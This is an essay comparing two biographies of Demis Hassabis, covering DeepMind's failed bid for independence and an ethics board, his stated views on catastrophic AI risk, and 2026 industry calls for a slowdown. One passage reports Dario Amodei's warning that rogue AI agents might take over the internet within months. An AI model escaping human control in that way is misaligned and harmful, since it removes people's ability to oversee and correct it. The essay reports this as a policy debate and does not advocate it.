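When Hassabis and Suleyman protested, Google offered to make DeepMind an autonomous unit instead. Google was about to reorganise itself as Alphabet, a group of companies with more freedom to run their own affairs. The founders discussed the offer with Google's leaders for a year and a half but got no legal independence. Google then proposed making DeepMind a full Alphabet company with its own profit and loss accounts, but withdrew that offer too because AI had become too important to its business.

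The third proposal was the spin-out, in which Alphabet would keep a stake and trustees would oversee DeepMind's work on superintelligence. This time Google put its offer in writing. According to a source who knew the agreement, it signed a term sheet promising $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal that the parties intend to make, and this one was not legally binding. Hassabis nevertheless liked to tell colleagues that Pichai himself had signed it. (Olson gives the sum as $16 billion in a later chapter.)

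The founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms and designed what they called a global interest company. It would give Google an exclusive licence to use its inventions to improve internet search, but put most of its money and staff into work such as developing medicines and fighting climate change. An operating board of nine would run it by majority vote. The board would consist of the three founders, Page, Pichai, Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, and three independent directors, whose votes would decide any split between the two sides. Six independent trustees would make sure the company kept to its ethical mission, and it would publish their names and decisions. The founders approached a former head of the CIA, a former vice-president, whom Olson named on Keen On America as Al Gore, and Barack Obama. Olson's source says that several of the people they asked accepted.

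In 2017 DeepMind took more than 300 employees to a hotel in Scotland, where Hassabis and Suleyman announced the plan and said they would complete it by September. Olson dates the retreat to May, a few weeks after AlphaGo's match in China, but the match was in late May, so June seems more likely. The staff were delighted. They would keep their technology company salaries while working for an organisation something like the United Nations or the Gates Foundation. They also had to keep the plan secret. Managers asked them to use a code name, such as "watermelon", or to discuss it only on encrypted apps, and some advised them to avoid Gmail, which belonged to Google.

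September passed, and managers kept saying that the separation was six months away. Employees began to notice how vague the plan was. Suleyman wanted the new rules to bind Google legally, but nobody could explain how that would work, or whether DeepMind could sue if Google later used its AI for military purposes. When managers asked staff to draft rules against using AI for "bad purposes", nobody could define those either. Military use was a real concern because Google had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help drones recognise targets, in 2017, and withdrew only after its employees protested.

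Hoffman looked at the lawyers' outlines and warned the founders that their interests differed from Google's. They had put hundreds of hours into the plan without being sure Google would approve it. In December 2019, Page stepped down as head of Alphabet and Pichai replaced him. When Pichai had wanted DeepMind to do more work for Google's products, Hassabis had often gone over his head to Page, and now he could not. DeepMind lost about $600 million that year, almost as much as Google had paid for it.

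On a video call in April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended and DeepMind would stay part of Google. An ethics board would oversee its work, but Google executives would fill every seat. He presented this as good news, since Google would keep funding AGI research and everyone would get a new DeepMind email address, but one engineer messaged a colleague that they had got nothing.

On *Keen On America*, Olson was unsure whether the call took place in 2020 or 2021, but her *Wall Street Journal* story, published a month after the talks ended, shows that it was 2021. Summarising that story in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Singh (2021) wrote that Google executives would make up most, but not all, of the new ethics board. It was still very different from the board the founders had wanted.

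A former senior manager told Olson that Google had spent five years letting DeepMind grow more dependent on it while encouraging false hopes, and she suspects this may have been the intention from the start. A less sinister explanation is that Page meant what he promised, but leadership then passed to Pichai, who had a business to run. Neither explanation fits all the facts. Google abandoned the first board while Page was still in charge, and Pichai had signed the term sheet.

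### Whose idea was oversight?

Olson asks directly whether the founders wanted to prevent harm or just to keep control. She does not settle the question, and her evidence about Hassabis is mixed.

At the beginning, oversight looks like Suleyman's project. He thought of the board and argued for it against the other two, and Olson describes him as its keenest supporter. He also set up a separate panel of eight outsiders to examine DeepMind's work with hospitals, and let them criticise the company in public. The panel had no legal power, and it closed when Google took over the health work. Olson writes that Hassabis seemed to doubt whether independent boards were practical, including the one planned for the spin-out.

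But the talks with Google continued after DeepMind removed Suleyman from management in late 2019. If Hassabis had only been humouring his friend, he could have dropped the plan then, when it was plainly annoying his new boss. Suleyman eventually came to think that AGI would be safer with Google than with a handful of trustees.

The founders' insistence on the board makes more sense as a way to keep control than as a way to get more money. They lost Facebook's higher offer because of it, and it made DeepMind harder to sell to anyone else. Hassabis and Suleyman meant to choose the first board's members themselves, and Legg told Olson that the founders wanted to keep some control in case a very powerful AGI became a threat. Musk, by then a competitor who had failed to buy DeepMind, took the harshest view. According to someone who was there, he told OpenAI's staff that Page believed Hassabis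 worked for him, when Hassabis really worked only for himself.

Olson's own doubts rest largely on how little DeepMind did about ethics while its leaders were negotiating. In 2020, fewer than a dozen of its nearly one thousand employees studied ethical questions. That is a fair criticism of a company that talked about ethics so much. But as Olson explains, ethics researchers mostly study the harm AI does now, such as racial bias, while safety researchers study catastrophic risk. Her count covers the first group, so it is weak evidence of how seriously Hassabis took the danger the board was supposed to deal with.

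Hassabis's desire for control was probably linked to his desire for safety. He planned to stop work near the end and bring in the best minds he could find, and he could not count on doing that if Google had the right to order him to continue. This gave him a practical reason to want legal protection from Google, even if he did not care much for committees. He may still not have wanted anyone to have the power to stop him. The first board would hardly have tested his willingness to be stopped, since the founders sat on it. The spin-out plan, which he presented to his whole staff, would have been a stronger test because its six trustees were to be independent and to publish their decisions. He never had to work under that plan, so the book cannot show how he would have reacted to being overruled.

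## Do reviewers and later evidence bear the portrait out?

Reviewers in 2024 mostly liked Olson's portrait of Hassabis, but they were judging her skill in portraying him. Evidence about the portrait's accuracy came later, from a second biographer and from Hassabis's own conduct.

### The reviews

The Los Angeles Times called Olson "a skillful biographer" and wrote that Hassabis and Altman "fairly leap off the page". Publishers Weekly also praised her eye for detail, but complained that a book framed as a clash of titans contains very little direct conflict between the two men, apart from one tense meal in 2020. In Dialogue Review's *Supreme power*, the management consultant Piers Cain described her Hassabis as an academic visionary on a "near-spiritual quest", and found both men egotistical as well as brilliant. None of these reviews compares her account of DeepMind with anyone else's, so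 their praise for its vividness is not evidence that it is accurate.

Reviewers also disagreed about what had happened to the two founders. Kirkus Reviews described a gradual erosion of idealism in a field driven by "reckless greed and ambition", and Publishers Weekly described humanitarian ideals turning into "brazen profit-seeking". Booklist's starred *Book Review* (2024) called both men idealists who had set out to keep AI away from large technology companies. This is closer to Andrew Hill's view, in Five Books, that corporate interests corralled them. The disagreement probably arose because Olson blames the founders' characters in some chapters and the companies' influence in others.

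The Los Angeles Times reviewer had a more basic objection, that Olson was "overly captivated by the potential of AI" and too inexperienced to recognise hype. The reviewer recalled the dot-com and cryptocurrency booms, wondered whether AI was "destined to fizzle out", and dismissed chatbots' writing as the generic English of press statements and student essays. The Star reprints the review in full as *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*.

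AI did not fizzle out, and Olson's excitement about it was better judged than the reviewer's doubt. By August 2026 the app for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in November that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. That finding does not fit the review's description of AI's output as "algorithmic recapitulations" of human work.

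When Andrew Keen, the host of Keen On America, raised the reviews with Olson, he described the complaint differently. He said the Los Angeles Times thought she had not addressed the ethics of AI, and that The Wall Street Journal's reviewer agreed. Olson completely disagreed. She pointed out that the middle of the book deals with how technology companies fund academic research, so that researchers measure AI by its power instead of its fairness or its effect on people's well-being. It also covers the Google researchers who warned about bias in language models and lost their jobs. She called the last quarter "almost like a polemic by me" and had worried while writing it that she was pushing too hard. Other readers had told her she was kind to the founders, and she said this was because she did not see them as having "malintent".

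This is a better reply to Keen than to the Los Angeles Times, whose main charge was that Olson believed AI would matter. She attacks the technology's effects while taking its power for granted.

Cain's criticism that Olson paid too little attention to China is harder for her to answer. Her explanation of the race depends on two American companies and the money they offered. But Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, he wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over China's. If Amodei is right, an independent DeepMind would have been under pressure to hurry too.

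### Mallaby's biography

Sebastian Mallaby published *The Infinity Machine: Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, and the Quest for Superintelligence* in 2026. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute. CFR says he talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed rivals, mentors, business partners and Suleyman, whom it describes as estranged from Hassabis.

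A biographer who spends thirty hours with his subject hears the subject's version of events more often than anyone else's. Olson's unnamed sources, who are former employees, make her account more critical of Hassabis. Where the two books agree, they are therefore probably right.

Mallaby's book, surprisingly, supports Olson's claim that Hassabis had a religious motive. Olson's evidence came mainly from anonymous colleagues, and Hassabis gave her a guarded answer about Spinoza. But he told Mallaby, in words that CFR quotes, that the true reason to build AI "was to draw closer to what might be called God", and he described an intelligence that may have designed everything around us. Spinoza's God does not design things, so this is much closer to what Olson's sources told her than to what Hassabis told her himself. Her boldest claim now has better support than she was able to print, though the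 new evidence is a single hedged remark from someone with long practice at explaining his mission to writers.

The books also agree that DeepMind ranked scientists above engineers. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, loved the respect that engineers enjoyed at that company. The reviewer adds that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws (the regular improvement of language models with more data and computing power) and fell behind for a while. Olson says much the same about Hassabis's preference for games.

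Olson and Mallaby describe Hassabis's views on safety differently. Olson writes that he rejected the idea that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Mallaby writes that he was never part of the crowd that gathered around the Singularity, but shared its belief in a "singleton", meaning here a single team building superintelligence with no rivals to race against. Hassabis imagined elite scientists together in a secluded research centre. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel in which a gifted boy trains to save humanity. Hassabis identified strongly with the boy.

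This is clearly the Avengers plan that Olson reports, and it fits Mallaby's portrait of Hassabis better than hers. It also suited his ambition, because the single team would presumably have been his. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Mallaby says the classic criticism of Hassabis is that his wish to be the person who brings AI to the world is "messianic" and distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby considered this normal for a successful founder.

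Olson and Mallaby give different reasons for the failure of the Facebook talks, and the difference affects how much credit the founders deserve. Olson writes that the talks collapsed because Zuckerberg refused the ethics and safety board. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby says Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both could be true, since a buyer who saw AI as one promising product among several would have been reluctant to accept a board to govern it. But Olson's reason makes Hassabis look principled, while Mallaby's suggests he wanted an owner who shared his ambition. Page did share it, but the reviewer thinks Google won mainly because it could also promise enough computing power.

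Mallaby dates Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind to early 2014. That would make it a late rival to Google's bid, whereas in Olson's account Musk had already failed when Page wrote to Hassabis. Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind. After losing to Google, Musk began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had made.

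Mallaby agrees more with Olson than with Hodson, who wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and, surprisingly for 2012, too mainstream. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked spending his time raising money.

Mallaby also adds to the story of the board's only meeting, at SpaceX. Musk and Hoffman came as Hassabis's guests and learned what DeepMind intended to do. In a passage that the LessWrong *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that they used this knowledge to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. Olson writes that Hassabis seemed to doubt whether independent boards were practical. If Mallaby is right, Hassabis had good reason to, because he had shown his plans to outsiders who were supposed to keep AGI safe, and two of them had helped start a competitor.

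Even so, he went back to one of them. Both books describe the same nine-seat board for the spin-out. In Olson's account, Hoffman warns the founders about Google. According to Axios, Mallaby reports that Hassabis and Suleyman also recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards independence, and that their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. At DeepMind's 2017 rate of spending, $1 billion would have lasted a little over two years. It could not have replaced the $15 billion Google had promised, but Google could not take it back. The pledge also makes Hassabis look more determined to leave than he does in Olson's account, where Suleyman is the driving force.

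After the attempt failed, Hassabis, in Mallaby's account, tried to gain influence from inside Google. For a time this went better than Olson's thesis would suggest. At the end of 2025, Gemini's progress led OpenAI to declare a "code red". OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, while Hassabis told Axios that Google's AI unit felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions of that kind. Google's profits had protected him from that commercial pressure but not from competition. He had told Mallaby "This is wartime" about five months after ChatGPT came out.

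Mallaby says Hassabis's goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power", which contradicts Olson's closing chapters, where both founders choose prestige and money. The contradiction over prestige is small, because many scientists want both to understand the universe and to win a Nobel Prize for it. The two writers are closer on whether Hassabis could have changed the outcome. Mallaby compares him to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb but could not control its use, and according to the LessWrong review, Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced, and points out that in much of Mallaby's own evidence, Altman and Musk start the race for reasons unconnected with China.

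### His public record on danger

In May 2023, while OpenAI and Google were rushing to release their chatbots, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed it, as did Altman. This was only about a month after the remark about wartime, and more than a year before *Supremacy* came out. Hassabis seems to have believed both that AI might end humanity and that his company had to win.

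Hassabis's later statements cover misuse as well as loss of control. In a fifteen-minute video that the chess news site ChessBase included in *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) in late August, he names two worries. The first is that "bad actors", from individuals to nation states, might turn AI built for curing diseases to harmful ends. ChessBase introduced the video as an explanation of why he worries about AI "going rogue", which is the site's wording. The recording may be older than the post.

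On 12 September 2026, Hassabis gave his clearest endorsement of the fear that Olson says he rejected. That morning, Amodei had published an essay arguing that AI companies needed to slow down and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Musk and Altman agreed within hours. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. New York time that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", though the details needed work. Berkowitz notes that the companies may have seen this as their only way to avoid harsher rules written by someone else.

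Executives in his position did not have to agree. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company should make sure its own models were safe. That is consistent with his refusal thirteen years earlier to let an outside board govern DeepMind's technology. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary.

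Earlier in 2026, Hassabis had himself proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models in areas that affect national security. It would be like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He thought the industry would probably have to pay for it, because it would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. DeepMind had accepted Google's money for the same reasons. Olson could fairly ask how long such a body would stay independent of the companies that funded it.

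On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, several AI leaders again called for limits. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous training, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. By VandeHei and Allen's account, his position was the least specific. Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". He had once objected that Hassabis relied too much on numbers and theory and too little on government, and Hassabis had now moved some way towards Suleyman's view.

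None of this proves what Hassabis believed in 2012, when he was joking with Musk about AI following people to Mars. AI was far weaker then, and he may simply have become more worried as it improved. Google also had less to lose than its competitors by supporting a slowdown, because it was behind. But the 2023 statement and Mallaby's account of the secluded research centre make it hard to believe that he ever dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Olson was probably right that he worried less than Tallinn and Musk did, but wrong to portray him as not believing in the risk.

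### From chief executive to chairman

In 2024 Olson told Keen On America there was "every possibility" that Hassabis "could become the next CEO of Google", a view she had heard from former executives of DeepMind and Google. Her main doubt was whether he would want to move to Silicon Valley. She was less optimistic in a later Bloomberg column, where she called his commercial record "sobering" and pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him his Nobel Prize, had not yet led to an approved drug in the United States. She wrote that he might remain a decorated scientist or become the architect of Google's next era.

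In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. He and Pichai both presented the change as his own choice. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", and planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two sources who knew his thinking and said that he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and that nobody had forced him out.

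The memos made the circumstances sound better than they were. Google's next main model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the news. Dan Shipper, an executive at another company, told his followers that Google needed to catch up at writing software, while Hassabis cared more about research such as world models, AI systems that learn to simulate an environment. That sounds much like the Hassabis in Olson's book, who loved god games and came late to language models.

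Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, treated the move as a promotion. But someone set on running Google would hardly have chosen to give up its most important division, so the move counts against the former Google executive's suspicion that Hassabis had planned to run the company all along. It fits Olson's larger argument better. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive, and some employees told Axios they saw this as a further loss of influence for a lab that had once been independent.

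Hassabis had meant to halt DeepMind's work when AGI was near, and by August 2026 he believed it was. As chief executive he had answered to Pichai and probably could not have halted Google's work by himself. As chairman he could only advise. Five weeks later he was backing Amodei's plan for a slowdown, which depended on rival companies and governments agreeing.
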